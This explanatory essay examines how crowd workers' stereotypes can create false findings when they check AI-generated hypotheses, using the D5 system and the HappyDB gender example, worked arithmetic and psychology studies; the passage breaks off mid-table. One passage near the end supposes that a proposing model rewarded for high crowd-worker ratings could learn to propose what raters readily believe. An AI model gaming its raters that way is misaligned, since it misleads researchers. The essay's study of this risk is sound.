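# Rater bias in human checks of machine-generated hypotheses: how implicit associations can confirm false findings

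## How crowd workers check machine-generated hypotheses

A machine-generated hypothesis is a statement that an AI system proposes, after reading data, about how two sets of items differ. The items may be drug reviews, political speeches or diary entries. Since the statement may be false, researchers have people read a sample of the items and judge whether it holds. But people who expect one group to show a trait more than another may see the trait where it is absent. This form of rater bias can lead to a spurious finding, in which the ratings confirm a difference that the items do not contain.

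The example is *HappyDB* (Asai, Evensen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 100,922 short texts about "happy moments". They were gathered in the spring of 2017 from 10,843 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each text describes something that made its writer happy in the past 24 hours or the past three months, in about twenty words on average. The writers also gave their gender, marital status and whether they had children. One moment reads "I had dinner with my husband", and another reads "I finally managed to make 40 pushups."

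Suppose a researcher divides the collection by gender to find out what women write about more than men do. The women's moments are Corpus A and the men's are Corpus B. An AI system reads some of each and proposes that the women's moments mention children or family more often. This hypothesis compares two large sets, so nobody can check it by reading a single text. Instead, a rater reads one moment at a time and judges whether the property "mentions children or family" is true of it. A rater can be a person or a language model, and a crowd worker is a rater whom researchers hire online for small paid tasks.

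### From two corpora to a list of proposals

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, turned this kind of comparison into a general task called D5 and built a system to perform it. Three of them had already helped to build a similar propose-then-check system, described in *Describing Differences Between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). D5 added a goal to the input, so the user supplies two corpora and a sentence or two on what they want to find out, such as how the side effects of two drugs differ. The group assembled 675 such problems, including the happy moments of women and men, with 4.4 million texts in total.

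The system first splits each corpus into an exploration half and a validation half. The language model proposes hypotheses from the exploration half only, and the raters later judge texts from the validation half. This serves the same purpose as holding back test data in machine learning. Any two sets of texts differ in some ways by chance, and a chance difference that the model finds in the exploration half will probably not appear again in the validation half.

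Random texts from two similar corpora may show little contrast, so the system chooses examples using a classifier trained to tell Corpus A from Corpus B. It starts with the texts that the classifier assigns most confidently, which show the sharpest contrasts. It puts up to 25 of these into a prompt with the user's goal and has GPT-3 list differences, then repeats this with other samples, including less clear-cut ones, until it has 60 hypotheses. For the happy moments, the texts easiest to recognise as a woman's are presumably those with phrases like "my husband", so the first prompts would include them.

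GPT-3 tends to phrase its proposals as comparisons ("is more likely to include slang"), which cannot describe a single text. A second prompt rewords these as properties ("includes slang"). A smaller language model, which Zhong and colleagues trained to imitate crowd workers' ratings, discards the proposals that look weak on the exploration half.

Checking matters because most raw proposals are wrong. Zhong and colleagues also made 300 artificial problems and planted a known difference in each. A randomly chosen, unchecked proposal from GPT-4 matched the planted difference in 8 percent of cases.

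### What the workers do

For each rating, a crowd worker sees one text and one property and chooses from six answers, which Zhong and colleagues convert into numbers. "Certainly yes" counts as 1, "likely yes" as 0.75, "neutral" as 0.5, "likely no" as 0.25, and "certainly no" as 0. The sixth answer, "confusing", is for cases that the worker cannot decide, and it enters the average as two separate scores of 0.5.

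Three workers rate each pair of text and property. The average of their scores, T(h, x), is the certainty, between 0 and 1, that property h is true of text x. An answer of "confusing" counts as two scores of 0.50, so it pulls the average towards the middle more than a single "neutral" does. If two workers answer "certainly yes" (1.00) and "likely yes" (0.75) and the third answers "neutral" (0.50), the text scores 0.75. If the third answers "confusing" instead, the text scores 0.69, the average of 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50.

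The workers all lived in the United States, earned about $12 an hour, and had passed an eight-question test on the instructions with at most one mistake. The instructions contain five worked examples, one of which warns against the halo effect, in which a reader credits a text with a property because it has a related one. Zhong and colleagues deliberately left out examples whose answer is "neutral", to discourage workers from choosing it. This gives cleaner numbers, but it also gives workers some encouragement to pick a side when they cannot quite tell whether a moment is about family.

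Examples in task instructions may influence what Mechanical Turk workers write. When Asai and colleagues were preparing their collection of happy moments, they tested instructions that included five sample moments. Words from the samples ("son", "morning", "enjoy") appeared in what workers wrote, so they dropped the samples. This is only indirect evidence about raters, because the workers were writing rather than rating.

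### The validity score and its test

From the ratings Zhong and colleagues compute a validity score, V, which is the average rating of the property in Corpus A minus its average rating in Corpus B:

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over texts in Corpus A − average of T(h, x) over texts in Corpus B

The score, V, runs from −1 to 1. If women's moments average 0.34 for "mentions children or family" and men's average 0.26, V is 0.08. Averages of 0.64 and 0.56 would give the same V. A V of 0.08 could come from eight moments in a hundred that plainly mention a child, or from a much larger number that the workers found slightly more family-like.

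Rating every text would cost too much, so the workers rate a random sample from each validation half, and V is an estimate. A one-sided t-test then gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in the sample if the property did not rate higher in Corpus A. A small p-value makes it unlikely that the gap arose only because the researchers happened to draw family-minded women and solitary men.

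The p-value accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled, not for bias in the ratings. Suppose workers rate women's texts as slightly more about family than they are. They will do so in any sample, so rating more texts in the same way will lower the p-value and make a spurious finding look more secure.

### Twenty-one findings under human review

The system produced 3,296 discoveries across all 675 problems. Zhong and colleagues could not afford to have people check them all, so they picked 21 by hand. Checking those cost about $1,500 in crowd work. Each of the 21 had to be fully relevant to the user's goal, typical of what someone might use the system for, and simple enough to judge without expert knowledge. It also had to seem likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. Because the 21 were chosen as promising candidates, their success rate does not estimate how many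 of the other 3,275 are true.

With 21 tests, a few may succeed by luck, so Zhong and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the cut-off for p-values so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the accepted findings are false. They chose 10 percent and kept 13 findings. The thirteenth, on disasters and crimes in news headlines, should probably have been dropped, because its p-value was 0.070 and the cut-off was about 0.062. The findings they kept include that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline, and that headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more than those from 2019. The procedure counts a finding as false if it is false by the workers' ratings, so the 10 percent limit does not account for any slant the workers share.

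"Mentions children or family" had the smallest p-value of the 13, at 0.00001, with V = 0.08. The p-value for the coronavirus headlines was larger, even though their V was 0.21.

That p-value is hard to reconcile with the other figures. With 200 texts from each corpus, a gap of 0.08 gives a p-value of 0.00001 only if the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Asai and colleagues found family words in 26.4 percent of the sentences in their collection, and ratings of a property that common should vary about twice as much. The p-value would then be closer to 0.02, which is still significant but much weaker evidence. Zhong and colleagues report neither the two averages nor the exact number of texts behind this finding, so readers can't resolve the discrepancy from the paper.

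### A warning that nobody tested

In their discussion of limitations, Zhong and colleagues warn that the family finding could be wrong "if the Turkers [Mechanical Turk workers] implicitly associate female activities as family-related". They did not test this possibility. They report no measure of the workers' associations and no comparison of ratings with and without signs of the writer's gender. They give the warning one sentence and call in general terms for future metrics to control for evaluators' biases.

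An implicit association is a link between a group and a trait that comes to mind automatically, whether or not the person endorses it. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), whom Zhong and colleagues cite for the idea, write in *Implicit Social Cognition* that its distinguishing mark is that past experience influences judgment in ways the person cannot detect by introspection. Asking the workers in a rating study whether they were biased would therefore not show whether they were, since an honest worker could answer no and be mistaken.

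Psychologists therefore try to measure such links indirectly. In an implicit association test (IAT), a person sorts words or pictures with two keys, and researchers infer the strength of a link from the person's speed. They score someone as associating women with family if that person sorts faster when "female" and "family" share a key than when "male" and "family" do, though psychologists dispute how much a single person's score means. According to Columbia University, the gender and careers version of the test often shows a relative link between women and family and between men and careers, so the association that Zhong and colleagues had in mind is common. It is unknown whether their own workers held it or whether it affected any ratings.

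The workers saw only a text and a property, with no label for the writer's gender. Any bias of this kind would therefore have to work through group cues, which are details in a text or its presentation that indicate which social group it concerns. "My husband" is such a cue, but it is also a mention of family, so a worker who says that "I had dinner with my husband" mentions family is right, whatever associations contributed to the answer. Associations can cause errors when a reader supplies what the text leaves out. Asai and colleagues use this sentence to show how much readers can infer. They say that "having a date night without the children" is one of the activities that could be extracted from it, though it is not explicitly in the text.

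Even a weak, infrequent inference could produce the finding. One step on the answer scale equals 0.25. If all three workers rated a third of the women's moments one step too high, say "neutral" where "likely no" was correct, and made no such error with the men's, V would rise by 0.083, the full size of the finding.

### Whether the texts differ, why they differ, and what the raters added

People discussing a result like this one tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the difference is in the texts, what caused it, and whether the raters created it.

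Mohamed and Mostafa (2019), in *Computing Happiness from Textual Data*, compared the texts without having crowd workers judge the property. They used software, which applies one rule to every text whoever wrote it, to find the words and topics that best separate women's happy moments from men's in the same collection. "Husband", "children" and "grandkid" were strongly associated with women, as was a cluster of words around sons, daughters, hugs and kisses. The word most strongly associated with men was "wife", and a cluster that included "girlfriend", "wife" and "marry" also leaned male. Men write about family too, but about different members of it. The women therefore probably did write more about children, but the word lists don show how large the difference is for "children or family" taken together, or whether it comes anywhere near 0.08.

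Even perfect ratings would not explain why the texts differ. Zhong and colleagues offer one alternative explanation, that women might mention people of all kinds more often, including family. Parenthood is another possible explanation. Mohamed and Mostafa found that writers who used the word "daughter" had 66 times the odds of being a parent, but they did not examine how gender and parenthood interact. In an invented example, half of the women but only 30 percent of the men are parents, and parents of either sex mention family in 55 percent of their moments, compared with 15 percent for everyone else. Women would then mention family in 35 percent of their moments and men in 27 percent. V would be 0.08 even though the raters made no mistakes and gender itself had no effect on how often people mention family.

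Recent research on D5-like systems has concentrated on this problem. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) let the researcher name the background variables that might confuse a comparison. Their methods then look for differences that hold among otherwise similar texts. For the happy moments, that would mean comparing mothers with fathers and childless women with childless men. In their example from American politics, talk of national parks appears to distinguish the parties only because public land is unevenly spread across the states. The procedure no longer uses crowd workers. In tests with planted differences, a language model decides which texts fit a hypothesis, and on real data, experts rate how useful the hypotheses are. Comparing similar texts deals with confounding in the texts but does not remove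 errors in the judgments, because a rater who reads family into a mother's moment more readily than into a father's will also do so within the group of parents.

Rater bias is the part of a measured difference that comes from the workers' judgments rather than the texts, and it can account for some or all of that difference. The women's moments might truly mention family more often, by 0.05, say, with the workers' expectations contributing the other 0.03. Or the texts might not differ at all. Because rater bias and a real difference can occur together, evidence of one does not rule out the other. The published result for the happy moments is a single V, computed from judgments that mix the text with the reader's expectations, and no further analysis of that number can separate them.

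## How raters' stereotypes produce a false finding

Crowd workers who associate women with family can produce a positive validity score even when two corpora mention family equally often. This happens if they misread texts more often in one corpus than in the other.

### How a detail about the writer becomes an extra "yes"

A worker might have to judge whether this invented happy moment mentions children or family: "Found the perfect dress for Saturday, then cooked a huge dinner to celebrate." The dress is a group cue suggesting that the writer is a woman. If the worker associates women with family, they will assume the dinner was with family, though the writer never names the guests, and answer "likely yes" even though the text mentions no relatives. Had the writer found the perfect tie, the same worker might have pictured a dinner with friends. One such mistake hardly matters, but dresses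 appear mostly in women's moments, so the extra "yes" answers accumulate in Corpus A.

Hiding the corpus name does not prevent this if the text reveals the writer's group. The problem is familiar in epidemiology. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists five common myths about measurement error, including the assumption that errors in recording a risk factor are unrelated to a disease if researchers recorded the risk factor before anyone fell ill. People with a strong family history of a disease, for example, may remember that history more accurately, and they are also more likely to develop the disease. The errors then differ between people who later fall ill and those who stay healthy.

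Readers can often guess a writer's gender from text. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, showed Mechanical Turk workers 20 tweets by one person and asked them to guess whether the writer was male or female. Individual guesses were right 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing "female". Mentions of family and beauty products made workers more confident in their guesses. Raters may therefore take a hint of family as a sign that the writer is female, and may also be more likely to read a hint as being about family if they already think the writer is female.

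Even without gendered words, a text's topic can be a cue to the writer's gender if the reader knows which topics are more typical of women or men. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, compared Facebook posts by women and men in the US Congress. "Sexual" and "assault" were among the words most typical of the women, and "Obamacare", "Iran" and "spending" were among those most typical of the men.

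Still, one happy moment gives a reader much less evidence of the writer's gender than 20 tweets do. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers read 300 reviews and tried to infer each reviewer's gender. They identified 35 reviewers as women, all correctly, and 18 as definitely men, together less than a fifth of the total. People probably reveal more about themselves in describing what made them happy than in reviewing a product, but nobody has counted how many of the happy moments contain a usable cue.

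The cue depends on the gender the reader assumes, which may be wrong. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), thousands of players guessed Twitter users' gender in an online game, and more than 10 percent of the users did not write as the crowd expected of their sex. A man whose moment reads like a woman's would also attract extra "yes" answers. These answers fall in Corpus B, so they make the false difference smaller.

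### The arithmetic of a spurious finding

How often raters report a property depends on three numbers. The true rate is the share of texts that have the property. Sensitivity is the share of those texts in which raters see it, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other texts in which they see it anyway. Together they give

observed rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

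This formula treats every answer as a yes or a no. It also works for D5's graded answers if sensitivity is replaced with the average score of texts that have the property, and the false-positive rate with the average score of texts that lack it.

Suppose women and men mention family equally often, in 20 percent of their moments. Raters recognise 95 percent of these mentions in both corpora, but they also wrongly see family in some moments that don't mention it: 12 percent of the women's and 2 percent of the men's.

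| Per 1,000 texts | Corpus A (women) | Corpus B (men) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention family | 200 | 200 |
| "Yes" ratings for these texts | 190 | 190 |
| Texts that do not mention family | 800 | 800 |
| "Yes" ratings for these texts | 96 | 16 |
| All "yes" ratings | 286 | 206 |
| Observed rate | 28.6% | 20.6% |

The validity score is 0.286 − 0.206 = 0.08, the same as D5's result for the happy moments, although the true difference is zero. I​t takes only one line to see where the 0.08 comes from. When the true rate and the sensitivity are the same in both corpora, the correct "yes" ratings cancel, which leaves

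V = (1 − true rate) × (false-positive rate in A − false-positive rate in B)

The second bracket is the false-positive gap, which is 10 percentage points here, so the second term is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. Rare properties are more vulnerable to this error because more texts lack the property, and raters can wrongly report it in any of them. At a true rate of 5 percent, the same raters would report family in about 16 percent of the women's moments and 7 percent of the men's, so women would appear to mention it more than twice as often.

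Raters can produce a gap of 10 points even if they read most of what women write correctly. Suppose they wrongly see family in 2 percent of texts without it when there is no cue to the writer's gender, and a cue that the writer is a woman raises that rate by 25 points, to 27 percent. They still judge almost three-quarters of these cued texts correctly. If 40 percent of the texts without family in Corpus A carry such a cue, and none in Corpus B do, the false-positive rate is 2 + (0.40 × 25) = 12 percent in A and 2 percent in B.

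Those assumptions are fairly demanding. If only 18 percent of the texts carried a cue, which is about the share of reviewers whose gender the three volunteers could tell, each cue would have to add 56 points to produce the same gap. At 25 points per cue, the bias would add 0.036 to V. Stereotypes could therefore quite easily account for part of a difference of 0.08, but they could account for all of it only if they were strong or the cues were common.

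The same error can also hide a real difference that runs against the stereotype. If men mentioned family in 30 percent of their moments and women in 20 percent, these raters would report 29.9 percent for men and 28.6 percent for women, reducing a ten-point difference to 1.3 points.

### Why accurate raters can still give a wrong answer

Rating mistakes can move a result in any direction when they depend on the group. They can only shrink a difference if raters make the same mistakes at the same rate in both corpora, because V then equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate). With a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 12 percent in both corpora, a true difference of 0.10 would appear as 0.083, and a true difference of zero would stay at zero. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias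 in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that mistakes always have this limited effect.

Overall accuracy does not reveal such mistakes. The raters in the worked example judge 93.4 percent of the texts correctly, 89.4 percent in Corpus A and 97.4 percent in Corpus B. A researcher who checked their answers against a mixed sample of correctly labelled texts would see only the combined figure and would probably be satisfied with it.

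In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0, and had three simulated annotators label them. The first was 85 percent accurate and made its mistakes at random, which gave an estimate of 0.62. The second was 93.6 percent accurate but missed side effects mainly in treated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37. The third was 93.8 percent accurate but missed them mainly in untreated patients, which gave an estimate of 1.43. Both of the more accurate annotators therefore produced estimates further from the true value than the first did. They missed real cases, whereas the stereotyping rater adds false ones, but either kind of mistake distorts a comparison if it is more common in one group.

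TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a real case in 448,000 comments from news sites. They compared human labels with those of Perspective, an automated classifier of toxic language, which was 92 percent accurate. Perspective labeled comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity as toxic somewhat too often. When they used its labels in a regression, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic. With the human labels, that relationship disappeared. This is close to the chain from cue to false "yes", except that a classifier made the mistakes and the human labels, which were treated as the truth, may also have been biased.

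### More texts

Adding texts reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not the bias. To measure how far a result stands out from sampling noise, researchers can divide V by its standard error, which is the typical amount by which V varies from one sample to the next. With n texts per corpus, one yes-or-no rating for each text, and observed rates a and b, the result is

z = V ÷ √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n]

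The next table applies this to the worked example, giving the typical result at each sample size and the chance that the finding passes a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level.

| Texts per corpus | z | p-value | 95% interval for V | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.20 | 37% |
| 500 | 2.9 | 0.002 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.00002 | 0.04 to 0.12 | over 99% |

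If the raters made the same errors in both corpora, the test would accept the finding 5 percent of the time at every sample size. Because their errors differ, the typical interval includes the true value, zero, with 100 texts per corpus but is narrow enough to exclude it with 500. A researcher who spends five times as much on ratings is therefore more likely to publish a mistake. Van Smeden and colleagues explain that a larger sample brings an estimate closer to its expected value under the error, which may differ from the true value.

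Surveys of Covid vaccination showed how large this effect can be, because their estimates could later be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two American surveys with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses per week. Both overestimated vaccination, with tiny margins of error because the samples were so large. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37 percentage points on average, while one with 2,700 respondents was off by 14. The errors in these surveys came mainly from who responded. In a rating study, error can also come from how people respond, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove either type of error.

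### More raters and higher agreement

D5 averages three workers' answers. If each worker has a 27 percent chance of seeing family in a cued text where there is none, their scores for such texts will average 0.27. Three hundred workers with the same tendency would also average 0.27, and V would still be 0.08.

A majority vote can do better than an average. If workers misread cued texts independently, two of three will seldom make the same mistake, so a majority vote among three would lower V from 0.08 to about 0.057, and a vote among nine would lower it to about 0.021. But some texts are easier to misread than others. Perhaps nearly everyone sees a family in the text about the dress and the huge dinner, and hardly anyone sees one in a text about a dress and a promotion. If nearly everyone misreads 27 percent of the cued texts and almost no one misreads the rest, voting barely changes V.

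*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the proportion of cases in which a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Voting therefore removes a weak shared tendency to err but not a strong one, whereas averaging keeps both.

The workers who guessed gender from tweets apparently made many of the same mistakes. Nine of them voting together were right 85.8 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, nine workers who were each right 75.7 percent of the time would have reached about 96 percent. Flekova and colleagues found that accuracy rose a good deal between one vote and three, but barely at all after five. Language models can also make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked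 the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent.

Agreement between raters is a standard sign of quality and rules out some problems, such as workers who click at random, but it cannot rule out a shared stereotype. When the same texts mislead nearly everyone, the workers agree almost perfectly and V is still 0.08. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can lead to wrong inferences even when accuracy and agreement are both high. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used language models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They found that agreement between human annotators on a task did not predict how often the models' labels led to a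 wrong conclusion. Human labels defined the right conclusion, so a stereotype shared by all the humans would not have counted as an error.

Repeated agreement can make a researcher more confident in a wrong label. Suppose raters confirm correct labels 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 30 percent of the time. Each confirmation then triples the odds that a label is correct, so five confirmations raise even odds to 243 to 1. But if a shared bias leads raters to confirm this wrong label 90 percent of the time as well, the confirmations provide no evidence and the odds should stay even. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that under a lasting shared bias, methods that treat judgments as independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label. They also identify conditions in which no amount of repeated inspection can distinguish the biased case from the correct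 one.

More elaborate ways of combining answers often have the same weakness. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) describes two classic methods. The Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each worker gives each answer for each true label, and GLAD estimates each worker's ability and each item's difficulty. Both can give less weight to a careless worker, but neither has a term for a worker who is careful with men's texts and overgenerous with women's. If most workers share that habit, the model's estimates will tend to match their consensus, even where it is wrong.

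### Held-out texts, multiple tests and shuffled labels

D5's other safeguards protect only against chance findings. Women mention dresses in the validation half too, and the workers who rate it have the same associations, so the false-positive gap will reappear.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not help either, because it is only reliable if the p-values are valid. With 500 texts per corpus, the biased hypothesis in the worked example has a 90 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05. If a researcher tests several such hypotheses, the share of false findings can far exceed the intended 10 percent, and the procedure's output would not reveal it.

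A permutation test makes few assumptions about the data, but it would still confirm the false finding. The researcher pools all the ratings, shuffles the corpus labels, recalculates V, and repeats this thousands of times. If hardly any shuffle gives a V as large as the original one, the researcher concludes that the difference is not due to chance. With 1,000 texts per corpus, the worked example has 492 "yes" ratings in all. A typical shuffle would put about 246 of them in Corpus A, give or take 10. The real count is 286, which practically no shuffle would match.

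The test correctly detects higher ratings in Corpus A. But the researcher shuffles the corpus labels after the workers have read about the dress and recorded their answers, so each text keeps its rating. Shuffling breaks the link between ratings and corpora whether the texts or the people reading them created it. To distinguish these two sources, a researcher would have to change the cues before anyone rates the texts.

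### A proposing model that shares the stereotype

Rater bias would do limited damage if a system proposed hypotheses at random, because most properties, such as "mentions the weather", probably do not fit any strong stereotype about women or men. In D5, however, the prompt to the proposing model includes the user's goal, which describes how the two corpora came about, so the model can draw on whatever it has learned about women and men in general. Field and Tsvetkov note that models absorb and amplify biases in their data. A model that links women with family may propose the family hypothesis on weak evidence from the moments themselves, and workers with the same association will be ready to confirm it.

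The filter that Zhong and colleagues trained to imitate crowd workers could strengthen this effect. If the filter also learned the workers' mistakes, it will favour hypotheses that benefit from them. Flekova and colleagues showed that a model can learn such errors. They trained one gender classifier on the genders Twitter users reported for themselves and another on the guesses of workers, who too often mistook men for women. The first classifier recognised 86 percent of the men in a new sample, and the second recognised 79 percent.

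If the proposing model favors stereotypes, it can multiply the false findings even when the raters become no more biased. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are false. Ten of the false ones fit a stereotype and have a 90 percent chance of acceptance, as in the worked example with 500 texts per corpus. The other 80 have the normal 5 percent chance, so about 13 false findings get through in total. If 30 of the 90 false proposals fit a stereotype instead, about 30 get through, and 27 of those are stereotypical.

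Training a model to propose whatever scores well could make matters worse. Zhong and colleagues tried this on a simpler task, describing groups of four texts, with a language model scoring its own proposals in place of human raters. After training, the average validity score rose from 0.22 to 0.37 when the model rated the proposals, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 when crowd workers did. If developers instead rewarded a model for high ratings from crowd workers, it might similarly learn to propose what workers readily believe, even where the texts offer little support. Researchers could then easily mistake the model's proposal and the workers' ratings for two independent confirmations.

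### When the stereotype is true

Stereotypes are sometimes accurate. The word counts for the happy moments suggest that women probably write more about children. Flekova and colleagues concluded that workers guessing gender relied mostly on accurate stereotypes, although they sometimes overemphasised them. A rater who fills a gap in a text with a true belief is arguably making good use of the available information.

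This defence fails for "mentions children or family". Even if the huge dinner was a family dinner, the text does not mention a family, so "yes" is the wrong answer. The defence is stronger for a looser property such as "describes time spent with family", where the worker has to judge what happened.

Suppose 100 women's moments and 100 men's moments describe a dinner without naming the guests, and family was present at 60 of the women's dinners and 40 of the men's. A rater who tosses a coin will be right about half of the time. A rater who answers "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man will be right 60 percent of the time, and so is more likely to judge any single text correctly. But this second rater reports a difference of 100 points between the groups, when the true difference is 20, while the coin-tosser reports none. If such dinners made up a tenth of each corpus, the second rater's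 habit would add 0.08 to V.

A more careful rater might score every woman's dinner 0.6 and every man's 0.4. The averages would then differ by 20 points, which is correct. But the rater would have given the same scores if family had been present at half of the dinners in both groups. The scores for these unclear texts reflect only what the rater already believed, and they are correct only because that belief happens to fit this collection.

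Whether this matters depends on what the ratings are for. Someone who needs the best guess about one text may reasonably want a rater to use everything they know, but a researcher testing whether women write about family more than men do needs ratings that could support or contradict that hypothesis. If the raters rely partly on what they already believe about women and men, a reader who shares their belief will take V as new evidence for it and count the belief twice.

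## Evidence that implicit associations change ratings

The worked example assumed that a cue to the writer's gender makes raters 25 percentage points more likely to see family in texts that don't mention it. Psychologists have found that people with stronger implicit associations judge ambiguous behaviour and faces differently, but the differences were small in the largest samples. No published study appears to have given an IAT to people who rate machine-generated hypotheses. Zhong and colleagues' warning about the family finding therefore rests on research into other kinds of judgment.

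### Judging a person by unclear behaviour

The experiments closest to the family example tested whether a person's group affects the traits others see in them. Gawronski, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2003), in *It's in the mind of the beholder*, used an IAT to measure how strongly participants linked a group with its stereotypical traits. In two experiments, a person's group affected how strongly participants attributed those traits to that person, but only among participants with strong associations. Those with weak associations relied on what they had learned about the individual. Mangels and Degner (2023), in *When the punk wishes you a great day, he still appears friendly*, describe these as gender stereotypes, so the result is especially relevant to the happy moments of women and men.

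A third experiment tested whether some participants had simply paid more attention to gender than others. It used a memory task called "Who said what?", in which people read statements by several speakers and later try to match each statement to its speaker. Someone who often mistakes one woman for another has noticed the speakers' gender but has not kept the individuals apart. Participants with strong associations were no more likely than others to sort the speakers by group, but they relied more on stereotypes and distinguished less between individuals. Two raters might therefore both realise that a woman wrote the moment about the dress and the huge dinner, but only the one with the stronger association would assume that her family was there.

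Gawronski, Geschke and Banse (2003), in *Implicit bias in impression formation*, found that participants' associations with a person's group influenced how they interpreted that person's ambiguous behaviour, which in turn influenced what they concluded about the person's character. Motivation to avoid prejudice did not weaken this effect. Among participants with that motivation, however, associations no longer predicted how much prejudice they openly expressed. Wanting to be fair may therefore change what raters say about women and men but not how they read a text.

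These experiments compared people who already differed in their associations and who may also have differed in age, politics or experience, any of which could affect how they judge others. The second study also measured whether participants linked a group with good or bad, whereas the family hypothesis depends on a link between women and a topic. Amodio and Devine (2006), in *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias*, argue that these are separate kinds of association. They propose that stereotypes should predict judgments and impressions, while feelings about a group should predict behavior such as how close people choose to sit to its members. If they are right, a test of whether someone likes women would poorly predict whether that person reads family into women's texts.

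An older experiment came closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers controlled whether a stereotype was on participants' minds. In *Implicit Stereotyping in Person Judgment*, Banaji, Hardin and Rothman (1993) had 81 students unscramble 45 sentences. Half of the students got 30 sentences describing dependent behaviour, such as "can't make decisions", while the other students got only neutral ones. In what seemed to be a separate study, the students then read about either Donna or Donald, who did the same mildly dependent things, and rated that person's dependence on a ten-point scale.

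After the neutral sentences, students rated Donald's dependence at 7.22 and Donna's at 6.26, a difference that could easily be chance. After the sentences about dependence, Donna's rating rose and Donald's fell to 5.83, so students now rated her as more dependent than him. A parallel experiment with 141 students used aggression, a trait more often associated with men. Sentences about aggression raised Donald's ratings but not Donna's.

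So the students in the neutral condition knew the stereotype but did not apply it, because nothing had brought it to mind. The question "does this text mention children or family?" might bring it to mind for a crowd worker, since it names the topic just before the worker judges the text. But a single question is a much weaker prompt than 30 sentences about stereotypically female behaviour. The dependence experiment also had only about 20 students per condition, and Banaji and colleagues did not measure anyone's associations, because the IAT did not yet exist.

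### Anger in Black and white faces

Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003), in *Facing Prejudice*, showed 24 white American students four short animations of faces changing from angry to happy. The Black and white faces differed only in skin tone and hair. Students pressed a key when they thought the anger had gone. Students with a stronger preference for white people on the IAT tended to see anger for longer on the Black faces (a correlation of 0.46), but IAT scores hardly predicted responses to the white faces (0.09).

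In a second study, Hugenberg and Bodenhausen showed 24 other students faces that changed from neutral to angry. Students with higher scores saw anger sooner on the Black faces. This suggests that the late responses in the first study did not come only from hesitating over Black faces, which would have made these students slow again. In both studies, how warmly students said they felt towards Black and white people did not predict their responses.

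The following year, the same two researchers used faces that could pass for either Black or white (Hugenberg and Bodenhausen, 2004, *Ambiguity in social categorization*). Students with higher IAT scores were more likely to classify such a face as Black when it looked angry. Again, students' self-reported attitudes did not predict their answers. The result held whether students took the IAT before or after judging the faces, so the test itself had probably not prompted them to think about race.

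All of these studies were small. With 24 people, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.73. In *Look Black in Anger*, Hutchings and Haddock (2008) repeated the experiment on ambiguous faces with 82 white British students, 73 of them women. Students with high IAT scores classified 5.12 of the nine angry faces as Black, compared with 4.39 for students with low scores. This is weak support for the original finding, because the difference is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test, and the interaction testing whether the effect was specific to angry faces had a p-value of 0.08.

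Hutchings and Haddock also asked students to rate the intensity of each expression on a nine-point scale. Students with high scores gave an average of 8.02 to the ambiguous angry faces they had classified as Black and 7.45 to those they had classified as white. Students with low scores rated both about the same. Rating intensity is closer to what crowd workers do in D5, but the students had decided for themselves which faces were Black. Thinking a face was Black may have made them see more anger in it, or the reverse.

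The pattern did not appear for clearly Black or clearly white faces. Hutchings and Haddock suggest that people correct themselves when a prejudiced answer would be obvious. If raters of text do the same, a plain statement that the writer is a woman could distort their ratings less than a subtle hint would, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Axt, Bar-Anan and Vianello ran a much larger test in *The Relation Between Evaluation and Racial Categorization of Emotional Faces*. They recruited more than 7,000 online volunteers, none of whom described themselves as Black, and measured how much more often each person classified faces as Black when they looked angry than when they looked happy. The next table compares the correlations with IAT scores. The figure for Hutchings and Haddock is converted from the difference they report.

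| Study | People | Judgment | Correlation with IAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
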